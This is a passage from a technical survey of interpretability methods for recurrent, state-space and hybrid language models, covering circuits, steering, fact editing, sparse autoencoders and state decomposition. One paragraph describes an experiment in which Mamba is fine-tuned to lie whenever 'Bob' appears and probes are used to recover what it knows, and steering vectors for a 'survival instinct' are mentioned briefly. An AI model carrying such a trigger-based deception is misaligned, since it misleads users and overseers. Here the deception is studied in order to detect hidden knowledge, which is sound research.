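The network also gains time by walking in circles without touching a box, which lowers its reward. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that normally occur in the first five moves. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original course for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, standing still replaced more of the circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. The circles therefore seem to mainly give the network more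 time to compute, though a few may be accidental.

### Turning small networks into programs

For much simpler tasks, a program can replace the network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated converting networks to programs with a method called MIPS. It first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form, clusters the hidden states, and tries to label the clusters with whole numbers or bits. If the labeling works, the network's update becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

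In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the sum's current digit and the carry. The resulting Python program used the addition method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues proved with a verification tool that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof extends to the network only as long as the hidden states stay in their clusters.

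MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their networks had failed to learn perfectly, so this rate applies to favourable cases. Some conversions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. Others failed because the network computed with continuous quantities, for example to find the most frequent number in a list, so its states didn't form a finite set.

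Even a correct program can be hard to understand. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, MIPS without the simplification step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With simplification, the program had five variables, each passing its value to the next. Fixed-point analysis gives a misleading picture of this kind of chain. MIPS handles it by using the Jordan normal form, a standard form for matrices that doesn't need a full set of eigenvectors.

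### A stricter standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, uses a different standard for explaining a network. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. For ARC, explaining one of these models means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, in which the model's accuracy is deduced from its weights rather than measured in trial runs.

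ARC judges an estimate in two ways. The first compares its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, adds up the surprise, in bits, of every result in the explanation that couldn't have been predicted, plus any surprise that remains about the model's true accuracy. ARC considers the model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

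The worked example has 10 parameters and two hidden units. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and must give the position of the second-largest, which here is simply the smaller one. ARC derived a perfect version by hand:

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}h_t+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}x_t\right),\qquad \text{logits}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}h_2 .$$

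ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $h_0=0$. For the inputs 3 and 5, the state is (3, 0) after the first input and (2, 0) after the second. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, the logits are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$.

The trained network has weights with the same signs but different sizes. The difference between its logits is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger shows that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, and there the coefficients agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, so errors can occur only in a thin sliver beside the line. The sliver contains about one input in $2\pi\times2^{11}\approx13{,}000$, which is very close to the measured error rate. The checks add about 40 bits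 of surprise, which ARC considers a plausible match for the optimisation that training performed.

Checking every region becomes impractical for longer inputs, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network.

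The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, with 16 hidden units that read ten numbers. It finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. Two of its units together keep track of the largest number so far. If $u$ and $v$ are their values, the update is approximately

$$u'=u+v,\qquad v'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-u-v).$$

For the inputs 2, 5 and 3, the pair $(u,v)$ goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0), so the sum is 2, then 5, then still 5. Three more units build on this pair. One calculates how far the latest input falls short of the largest so far, and the other two make the same comparison with a maximum that leaves out one of the recent inputs. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those of the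 hand-built one. The approximation errors also add up, so the analysis doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

Sampling is hard to beat for estimating this accuracy, since 10,000 random inputs determine it to within about 0.2 percentage points. A researcher who only wants to know which features the network uses has already learned a lot from the five units. ARC's standard matters more for rare failures, which sampling may miss. An account of how the network usually succeeds can leave out the details that make it fail on the other 4.7% of inputs. The Sokoban explanation also doesn't predict which levels the network will fail.

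ARC has set the 432-parameter network as a public challenge and says that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough. Its work has since turned to untrained networks, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies feedforward networks with random weights. ARC has launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its algorithms for these networks. The paper lists trained networks as a key open challenge and suggests that explaining them will probably require access to the training process as well as the final weights.

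## Do probing, editing and circuit-finding work on state-space language models?

Methods that read or change the residual stream work on state-space language models almost unchanged, because these models also have a residual stream. Tracing how information moves between tokens requires more adaptation, because a state-space layer has no attention pattern to inspect or cut. According to the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still an open question how recurrent states store information and how to trace causal effects through their updates. Most of the evidence comes from Mamba, and the first tests date from 2024.

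### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba stacks one kind of block instead of using separate attention and MLP layers. Each block takes the residual-stream vector $r_t$ at token position $t$ and does the following.

1. Two weight matrices, $W_a$ and $W_g$, turn $r_t$ into two wider vectors. One, $a_t$, goes on to the recurrence, and the other, $z_t$, serves as a gate in step 4.
2. A short convolution replaces each entry (channel) of $a_t$ with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the three before it. After a smooth nonlinear function, SiLU, the result is $x_t$.
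3. Each channel updates its own hidden state by Mamba's selective rule, $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$, and reads out $y_t=C_th_t$.
4. The block multiplies $y_t$, channel by channel, by the SiLU of $z_t$. A gate value near zero silences its channel.
5. A third matrix, $W_o$, converts the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds it to $r_t$.

A researcher can patch or ablate any of these vectors, the individual terms of the convolution, or the hidden state after a chosen token. Only steps 2 and 3 move information between tokens. Replacing $a_t$ affects both steps, because the state update comes after the convolution, while replacing $h_t$ does not affect the convolution.

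### Hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived an equivalent of an attention pattern by unrolling step 3. From an empty state, the first three states of a channel are

$$h_1=B_1x_1,\qquad h_2=A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2,\qquad h_3=A_3A_2B_1x_1+A_3B_2x_2+B_3x_3.$$

Multiplying by $C_t$ gives the output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,x_s,\qquad \alpha_{t,s}=C_t\,(A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s.$$

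For example, suppose the state is a single number, with $A_2=0.9$, $A_3=0.5$ and all $B$ and $C$ equal to 1. At position 3, token 1 has a weight of $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, token 2 has 0.5 and token 3 has 1.

Unlike attention weights, these weights don't go through a softmax, so they can be negative and need not sum to 1 (here they sum to 1.95). A token's weight also depends on the tokens between it and the current position. If token 2 had set $A_2$ to 0, token 1 would have no weight at position 3 or any later position, whereas an attention head could still attend to it. Because the state here is a single number, every later coefficient multiplies the weights of tokens 1 and 2 equally, so their ratio stays at 0.9 to 1. To change the relative weights of old tokens, a channel needs several state numbers that decay at different rates, which $C_t$ can then combine in different proportions.

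Each of those numbers has its own map, so Mamba has about a thousand times as many maps as a transformer. Ali and colleagues average them over channels to get one map per layer, but weights of opposite sign can cancel in the average.

The maps leave out the gate, $W_o$, and the convolution, which mixes parts of up to three earlier tokens into each "token" $x_s$. They also treat the coefficients as fixed, although changing token 2 would change $A_2$ and with it the weight of token 1.

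Ali and colleagues tested the maps on image classifiers by masking pixels in order of relevance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. With the maps combined across layers, masking the most relevant pixels first gave 18.8% for Mamba and 20.6% for a transformer, where lower is better. Masking the least relevant first gave 41.9% and 43.5%, where higher is better. Mamba may tolerate black patches less well, which would lower both of its scores. Either way, the maps identify relevant parts of an image about as well as attention maps do. This doesn't establish that a large weight between two tokens means the model depends on the path between them.

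### Steering, lenses and hidden knowledge

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three transformer interpretability methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model that can be trained in parallel. None of them traces information between tokens.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. For each of seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and a survival instinct, Paulo and colleagues computed the vector from pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. They subtracted the average activation for answers without the behaviour from the average for answers with it. In Mamba 2.8B, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer with the same pretraining data. Steering hardly changed refusal or sycophancy in either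 model. These figures are for the best layer at each steering strength, so steering at a layer chosen in advance would probably have less effect.

A recurrent model can also be steered through its hidden state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of difference between states and found that adding it also worked. Steering the residual stream and the state together had a slightly larger effect than steering just one, but less than the sum of the two, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already reaches the state. State steering has the practical advantage that one addition at the end of the prompt can affect the whole answer, because the state persists. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. With a vector made from "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV wrote a story in French about dogs.

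The tuned lens improves on the logit lens by training a small linear correction for each layer before decoding. It worked on Mamba and RWKV much as it does on transformers. Its predictions improved steadily with depth and beat the logit lens at every layer. In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly returned the input token. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, not because it is recurrent. A vector that has barely changed therefore decodes to the token it came from.

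For the third method, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer questions falsely when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and truthfully when it mentioned "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", using only cases where the two answers differ. A score of 1 means that the probe follows the truth, 0 that it follows Bob, and 0.5 that it does neither. The best probing method averaged 0.78 over 11 tasks, against 0.75 for BTLM. Scores ranged from 0.98 on one task to about 0.5 on two others. On one of these two, Mamba's own answers with "Alice" scored only 0.59, so there was little knowledge for a probe to find.

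### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, asked where Mamba-2.8B recalls facts such as the sport Michael Jordan played. They replaced Jordan with Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer, and then restored one clean activation at a time. The score was the share of the lost probability that came back:

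$$\mathrm{IE}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Across 400 facts, two places stood out: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Transformers show the same pattern, with MLP outputs mattering at the name and attention outputs at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the output of the state update behaved like attention, with strong effects only at the end of the prompt, but nothing behaved like the MLP. The gate's effects were strongest at the name, but even there they were weak.

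It was therefore unclear which weights to edit. ROME, an editing method for transformers, treats one MLP matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. It finds the key vector $k_*$ for a subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then adds a rank-one matrix $\Delta$ so that $(W+\Delta)k_*\approx v_*$. Sharma and colleagues used this method to insert 2,000 false facts, testing edits to $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ in every layer. An edit had to change the answer, still work when the prompt was reworded, and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged. Edits to each of the three matrices scored well over a range of early and middle layers, and $W_o$ did best overall. Edits to the gate matrix $W_g$ failed abruptly in some middle layers, although it had looked like the natural substitute for an MLP.

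They also tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's computation from a subject to its attribute. It reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

Attention knock-out was the hardest method to carry over. In a transformer, a researcher can stop one token from attending to another and leave every other connection intact. In a state-space model, simply subtracting a hidden attention term, such as $0.45x_1$ from the output at position 3 in the example above, does not remove token 1's influence, because the convolution has already mixed token 1 into $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a nonlinear function follows. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced $a_t$ at the chosen token with its average value, which blocks that token's path to all later ones.

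Across 700 facts, blocking the tokens outside the subject in early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to half. Blocking the subject lowered it in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, which suggests that the model passes on information about the subject in those later layers. The result resembles earlier findings in transformers, but the method can't isolate what reaches the last token directly, because all the tokens in between lose the blocked information too.

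### A circuit for indirect objects

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The task is to complete texts such as "Anna, Ben and Clara went to the shop. Clara and Anna gave a book to", where the answer is "Ben", the only name that isn't repeated. The model completed about 96% of the texts correctly.

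Several experiments suggested that layer 39 is a bottleneck. When a layer's input was replaced with its input from a copy of the text with one name changed, the effects were largest at layers 0 and 39. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then fed every layer's convolution the input from the changed text, which stopped useful information from moving between tokens, and restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every minimal set of restored layers, while layer 0 was absent from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to work mostly on each token separately.

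Patching the terms of the convolution in layer 39 one by one showed that the term that mattered was the previous token's, at the position just after each name. So the convolution moves a name one position forward before the name enters the state. It is not known why.

This made it possible to change names inside the model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to the state update at the position after each name, then subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for another. This changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions, but not with the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. Some earlier layer must mark the repeats, since the convolution in layer 39 reaches back only two tokens in this model. (A fault in training probably left its fourth term at zero.)

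To find the rest of the circuit, they adapted attribution patching for the connections between layers, so that it keeps a separate score for each token instead of adding the scores up:

$$\mathrm{score}_{i\to j}(t)=(\tilde o_{i,t}-o_{i,t})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial u_{j,t}}.$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is what layer $i$ adds to the residual stream at token $t$, $\tilde o_{i,t}$ is the same quantity for the changed text, $u_{j,t}$ is the input to layer $j$, and $M$ measures success at the task. Because the residual stream is a sum, the formula doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

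The smallest set of connections that kept accuracy above 85% scored 85.2%. Removing every connection out of layer 39 except those at the last token lowered accuracy only to 83.8%, so almost all of the layer's result passes through that token. The circuit is still incomplete because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't explain what layer 15 contributes or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a name.

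### Different mechanisms for recall

In these experiments, Mamba and transformers are similar mostly in where information is located. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences in how small models solve a recall task. A model reads pairs such as A 2, C 3, F 9, then the key C, and must answer 3. This is induction, as in the "Harry Potter" example, where a transformer stores the key ("Harry") at the position of its value ("Potter").

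Arora and colleagues trained models from scratch on texts with 32 key-value pairs. They corrupted the relevant key, then restored the clean vector at the second layer's input, one position at a time. The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for models of width 256. The Based architecture combines short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is related to the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid.

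| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

By the second layer, the transformer holds the key at the value's position, while Mamba has already finished the lookup and holds the result at the final key. A researcher who relied on the transformer circuit and patched only the value's position would find nothing in Mamba.

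Patching inside Mamba's first layer showed how one layer can both move information between tokens and retrieve it. In nine of the ten models that learned the task reasonably well, the convolution moved the key's information past its own value to the next key in the text, and the state update then handled retrieval. Mamba couldn't learn the task when the convolution covered only the current token. Names in layer 39 of the 370-million-parameter model also enter the state late, so this delay isn't limited to toy models.

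On a second task, in which the distance between related symbols varied, Mamba without the convolution learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's and reached 93.4%. So the mechanism depends on the task and the parts available, as well as the type of architecture. All of these models were small and trained on artificial data.

### Amplifying a bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to use this kind of analysis to improve performance. They used a method that splits a model's weights into sparsely used parts, and found that the spread of computation over those parts peaks at layer 20 of Mamba-130M. They read this as a bottleneck, where varied information has to pass through too few parameters. They then looked in that layer for directions whose activity varied strongly with the step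 size that controls the state update, and measured the damage from ablating each one. They multiplied the most important 435 by 5 and another 155 by 2.

The researchers report that steering produced an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, or 23.0% when cases where it made no difference are excluded. They chose the settings on the Pile, a general collection of text, rather than on the benchmarks, which is a strength of the design.

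Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with a gain of this size. For Mamba alone, Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, which is impossible if both use the same units. The 17.5% is for IFEval, a test of following instructions. In a separate comparison on IFEval, however, the steered and unsteered models both score 72.5%. Steering neighbouring layers lowered the score to between 59% and 69%, so that comparison shows only that layer 20 tolerates steering better than they do. The long-context results also need care, because the team cut the texts in LongBench v2, a benchmark for long documents, to 256 tokens.

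The steering covers 590 of 768 directions, or about 77%, which is a lot for a bottleneck. Mohan and colleagues also retrained a modified Mamba that did better on long-context tests, but they changed several parts of the architecture at once, so the improvement doesn't confirm their diagnosis. Their study shows that amplifying most of one layer can be harmless and may help, but it would take a clean replication to show that this relieves a bottleneck.

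### Retrieval in hybrid models

Hybrids pose a further problem because the two kinds of layer can share a task. Early ablations suggested a simple division of labour, with attention handling retrieval. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from three hybrids, two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba, and retrieval from the context fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads preserved it almost perfectly. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a transformer that kept its 20 most important retrieval heads and had the other 492 replaced with state-space heads. Only 5 of those 492 were about as important for retrieval as the attention heads.

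Recurrent layers matter more by other measures. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing them harms the prediction of ordinary text more than removing attention does. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that they also matter for retrieval itself. It gave each model a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the value of one key. Removing only the earliest recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less in all of them, even with every attention layer intact.

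That result alone would be misleading. In Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, replacing the whole first group of recurrent layers with a linear map applied to each token separately did not reduce accuracy on this task. So retrieval depends on these layers to re-encode each token, but not on their memory.

A later group of recurrent layers, just before the attention layer that does the lookup, has a more specific role. The experimenters took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied this group's output at the last token from the first prompt to the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's. Copying the output of any other group had no effect.

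Yet removing this group left accuracy at 100%. The next attention layer's share of attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer. In two smaller hybrids without such backups, accuracy fell to 13% and 0%. In the larger model, measuring only accuracy after ablation would have missed the layers that determine what the model looks up. The mechanism also seems fairly general. Replacing the corresponding layers in Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2, with those from Qwen3.5 restored accuracy to between 92% and 94% without training either model further.

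Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, a model has to find Alice before it can locate the ball. They copied the final token's residual vector from this story into another, where Alice is in the garden and the line that had placed her in the office places Bob in the kitchen instead. If the vector carries the finished answer, the model should favour "office". If it carries the position of the fact about Alice's location, the model should favour "kitchen", and if it carries Alice as a key for the next lookup, "garden". The baseline is the hall, a fourth place that none of these accounts predicts.

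Just before a late attention layer, the vector carried mainly the key. When Kale and colleagues moved Alice to another place in the second story, that place ranked highest of seven candidates in 67% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, where chance is 14%. Attention was then mainly responsible for turning the key into an answer. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which also has 24 recurrent layers, four attention layers accounted for 95% of this step. Swapping the outputs of certain recurrent layers changed which key reached the attention layer, so the recurrent layers carry the key to attention.

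But retrieval doesn't always end there. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the odds of the new fact rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids responded. The result counts against Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. Removing all attention may hide the recurrent layers' ability to retrieve, because in the hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, the key first becomes clearly readable at an attention layer. Without that layer, the later recurrent layers might have the fact in memory but no key to look it up with.

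## Do sparse features carry over, and can the recurrent state itself be decomposed?

Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes and patching, don't require a guess about what to look for. They work on the residual stream of a state-space model as they do on a transformer's, and they find many of the same features. The hidden state is harder to decompose, partly because it is often a matrix and partly because a recurrent network can store items without giving each one its own direction.

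### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ by $Dz(x)$, where the columns of the dictionary $D$ are the feature directions and $z(x)$, which is mostly zeros, lists how active each feature is. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives the training objective as

$$\mathcal L(D)=\mathbb E\Big[\lVert x-Dz(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

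The objective assumes that features are directions, that few are active at once, and that the activation is a vector. A recurrent state can break any of these assumptions. A network might distinguish two items by the magnitude of their representations rather than the direction, and a state that summarises a whole text might need many features at once. In models such as Olmo Hybrid, the state is a matrix.

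### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

The residual stream is a vector in both architectures, so it allows a direct comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with the 24-layer Mamba-130M. Both models learned from the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have a residual stream of 768 numbers. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of each model, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activations rose and fell most similarly:

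$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(z_i^{\text{Pythia}},\,z_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

Even two autoencoders trained on the same model don't find identical features, so the score needs something to compare it with.

| Pythia's features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |
| features of a second Pythia, trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| features from a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

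Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed did. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and more than 60% matched a Mamba feature about as well as they matched one in the second Pythia. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures. The matching features were also at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 5 of Pythia usually matched one near layer 10 of Mamba. Repeating the experiment with RWKV led to the same conclusion.

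The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12, and a maximum over more candidates tends to be higher. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. The evidence for shared features is therefore strongest for single-token features, where overlap is least surprising because both models process the same tokens.

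Wang and colleagues also traced induction in Mamba. In a text with "Harry Potter" and a later "Harry", the state of layer 17 mattered most for predicting "Potter". The convolution combined the two words, and the pair then entered that state at the token after "Potter". A transformer stores the pair at "Potter" itself. Mamba thus seems to use the same algorithm as a transformer, shifted by one position, with the convolution replacing the previous-token head and the state replacing the induction head. Wang and colleagues didn't know why the shift occurs.

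The indirect-object circuit and the small Mamba models of Arora and colleagues have a similar delay, so the shift is not unique to this model. To compare features without matching them afterwards, *SharedSAE* (2026) gives each language model its own encoder and decoder, but uses one dictionary for all the models and requires the same features to be active in each.

### What the residual stream leaves out

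A recurrent layer adds to the residual stream only what the current token's query retrieves. Suppose a matrix state holds two values under perpendicular keys of length 1:

$$S=v_1k_1^\top+v_2k_2^\top,\qquad Sk_1=v_1 .$$

A query equal to $k_1$ returns $v_1$ and adds nothing about $v_2$ to the residual stream, though a later token may retrieve $v_2$. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream can find what each token wrote to the state and read from it, but not what the state still holds. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small relative of the Qwen hybrid in the previous section, each head's state has 16,384 entries (128 × 128), and a query returns 128 numbers.

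A researcher could flatten the matrix into a vector of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on it. But each dictionary entry would be an arbitrary matrix that may blend many of the model's writes, so the researcher couldn't swap it for a single write.

### Dictionary entries shaped like the model's own writes

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gave the dictionary entries, or atoms, the same shape as the writes. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, each token adds $\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$ to the state, where the gate $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the write. This is a matrix of rank 1, meaning the product of a single column and a single row. WriteSAE's atoms are products $u_iw_i^\top$, in which $u_i$ plays the role of a value and $w_i$ that of a key. Training minimises

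$$\Big\lVert(S_t-\bar S)-\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}a_i\,u_iw_i^\top\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average state and $a_i$ the activation of atom $i$, plus a term that revives unused atoms. An atom takes 256 numbers to store, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted one.

The main experiments used heads from layers 1, 9 and 17 of Qwen3.5-0.8B and 5,000 passages of web text. In the head that Young studied most closely, only 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text. Of these, 222 resembled the writes at the positions where they were active. Young calls these 222 atoms "registers" and the other 94 "bundles". The resemblance is modest, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 for the registers, though unused atoms score about 0.001.

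Young then tested whether an atom could replace a real write. At a position where the autoencoder was active, Young removed the model's write, inserted the most active atom at its learned strength and let the model continue. The table gives the median divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the normal ones (0 means no change). For comparison, Young also tried deleting the write without replacing it, and replacing it with a random atom at the same strength.

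| Layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Learned atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. It removed about 63% of the damage from deletion in layer 9, but less than 30% in the other two layers. Registers and bundles did about equally well, so an atom did not need a high similarity to the model's write to be a good replacement.

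The sizes of these divergences are hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. Deleting every write at which a register was active raised the prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token over 20 passages, and a footnote gives the median divergence after a deletion as 0.0005, not around 1. The 92.4% figure doesn't depend on the scale of the divergences, but if deleting a write does almost no harm, doing better than deletion is an easy test to pass.

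Young also compared WriteSAE with a simpler method that trains an ordinary autoencoder on the written-out matrix and takes the closest rank-1 matrix to each atom. The percentages are again the share of positions where the atom did better than deletion.

| Model | Form of the write | WriteSAE | Ordinary autoencoder, reduced to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | rank 1 | 91.25% | 91.36% |
| Mamba-2 370M | diagonal | 82.85% | 76.30% |
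| RWKV-7 1.5B | rank 2 | 45.3% | 47.8% |

On the model that WriteSAE fits best, the special shape made no difference. Young attributes this to the forget gate, which already leaves the state close to rank 1, so both methods find the same direction. The shape helped on Mamba-2, where a larger test with 100 atoms gave 88.1%. On RWKV-7, both methods did slightly worse than chance. Young writes that learned atoms still beat deletion there, but these figures contradict that.

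Model size was also a problem. In one head of Qwen3.5-4B, the atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, even though that head's autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than the 0.8B model's. Rebuilding the state is a different goal from imitating a write, and Young suggests training directly for imitation.

The main version of WriteSAE allows 32 active atoms at a time. When Young replaced that limit with a weak penalty, about 1,142 of the 2,048 atoms were active at once, and the reconstruction error fell to roughly a quarter. This result gives no sign that the state is naturally sparse, although a stronger penalty would have lowered the count. The dictionary also isn't unique, since fewer than 1% of its atoms had a close match when training started from another random seed.

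### Predicting and changing the output through the state

If an atom enters the state at position $t_0$, later steps shrink it and later queries read it. Young combined these effects into an estimate of how much the atom changes the score of a given token at position $t$:

$$\Delta\ell\approx G\,(w_i\cdot q_t)\,(u_i\cdot o).$$

$G$ is the product of the forget gates between the two positions, $q_t$ is the query at $t$, and $o$ is the token's row in the output matrix.

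The paper reports that this formula explains 98% of the variation in the measured changes (median $R^2$) and says it has no fitted parameters. But its appendix describes fitting $G$ by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and token. With so many fitted values, a high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the formula has predictive power. In a separate test of 2,000 edits at single positions, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. On Mamba-2 and the 4B model, its predictions were less accurate than always predicting the average change.

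Knowing the direction is enough to steer the model crudely. Young wrote a matrix chosen to promote a particular token into three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of a normal write. For tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. The edit failed in the other 900 of the 1,200 trials, whose targets included rare words and words unrelated to the context. The experiment doesn't test the dictionary, because Young calculated the promoted direction from the model's output weights.

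A test with learned features gave a smaller effect. Amplifying the features of Qwen3.5-4B that were most active at sentence boundaries cut the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random features twice as much raised it to 19.0. The same approach did not change the number of proper nouns, apparently because the dictionary for the chosen head had no feature specific to them.

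### Features that are not directions

WriteSAE changes the shape of the features but still treats them as directions. The clearest counterexample to that assumption comes from networks small enough to test exhaustively. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, so the final hidden state had to hold the entire sequence. GRUs of all sizes learned the task, repeating 95% to 100% of sequences exactly.

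The smallest networks stored each token at a different scale. For a simplified version, let token $a$ be the vector $(1,0)$, let $b$ be $(0,1)$, and let each position count a tenth as much as the one before. The sequence $a,b,a$ then becomes

$$(1,0)+0.1\,(0,1)+0.01\,(1,0)=(1.01,\ 0.1).$$

The largest component identifies the first token, $a$. The network outputs $a$, receives it back as input and subtracts it from the state. This leaves $(0.01,0.1)$, where $b$ is the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. No direction represents "$a$ in third place". Removing the direction of $a$ would delete both the first and third tokens, and an autoencoder that found this direction would assign it a single activation of 1.01, which combines the two tokens.

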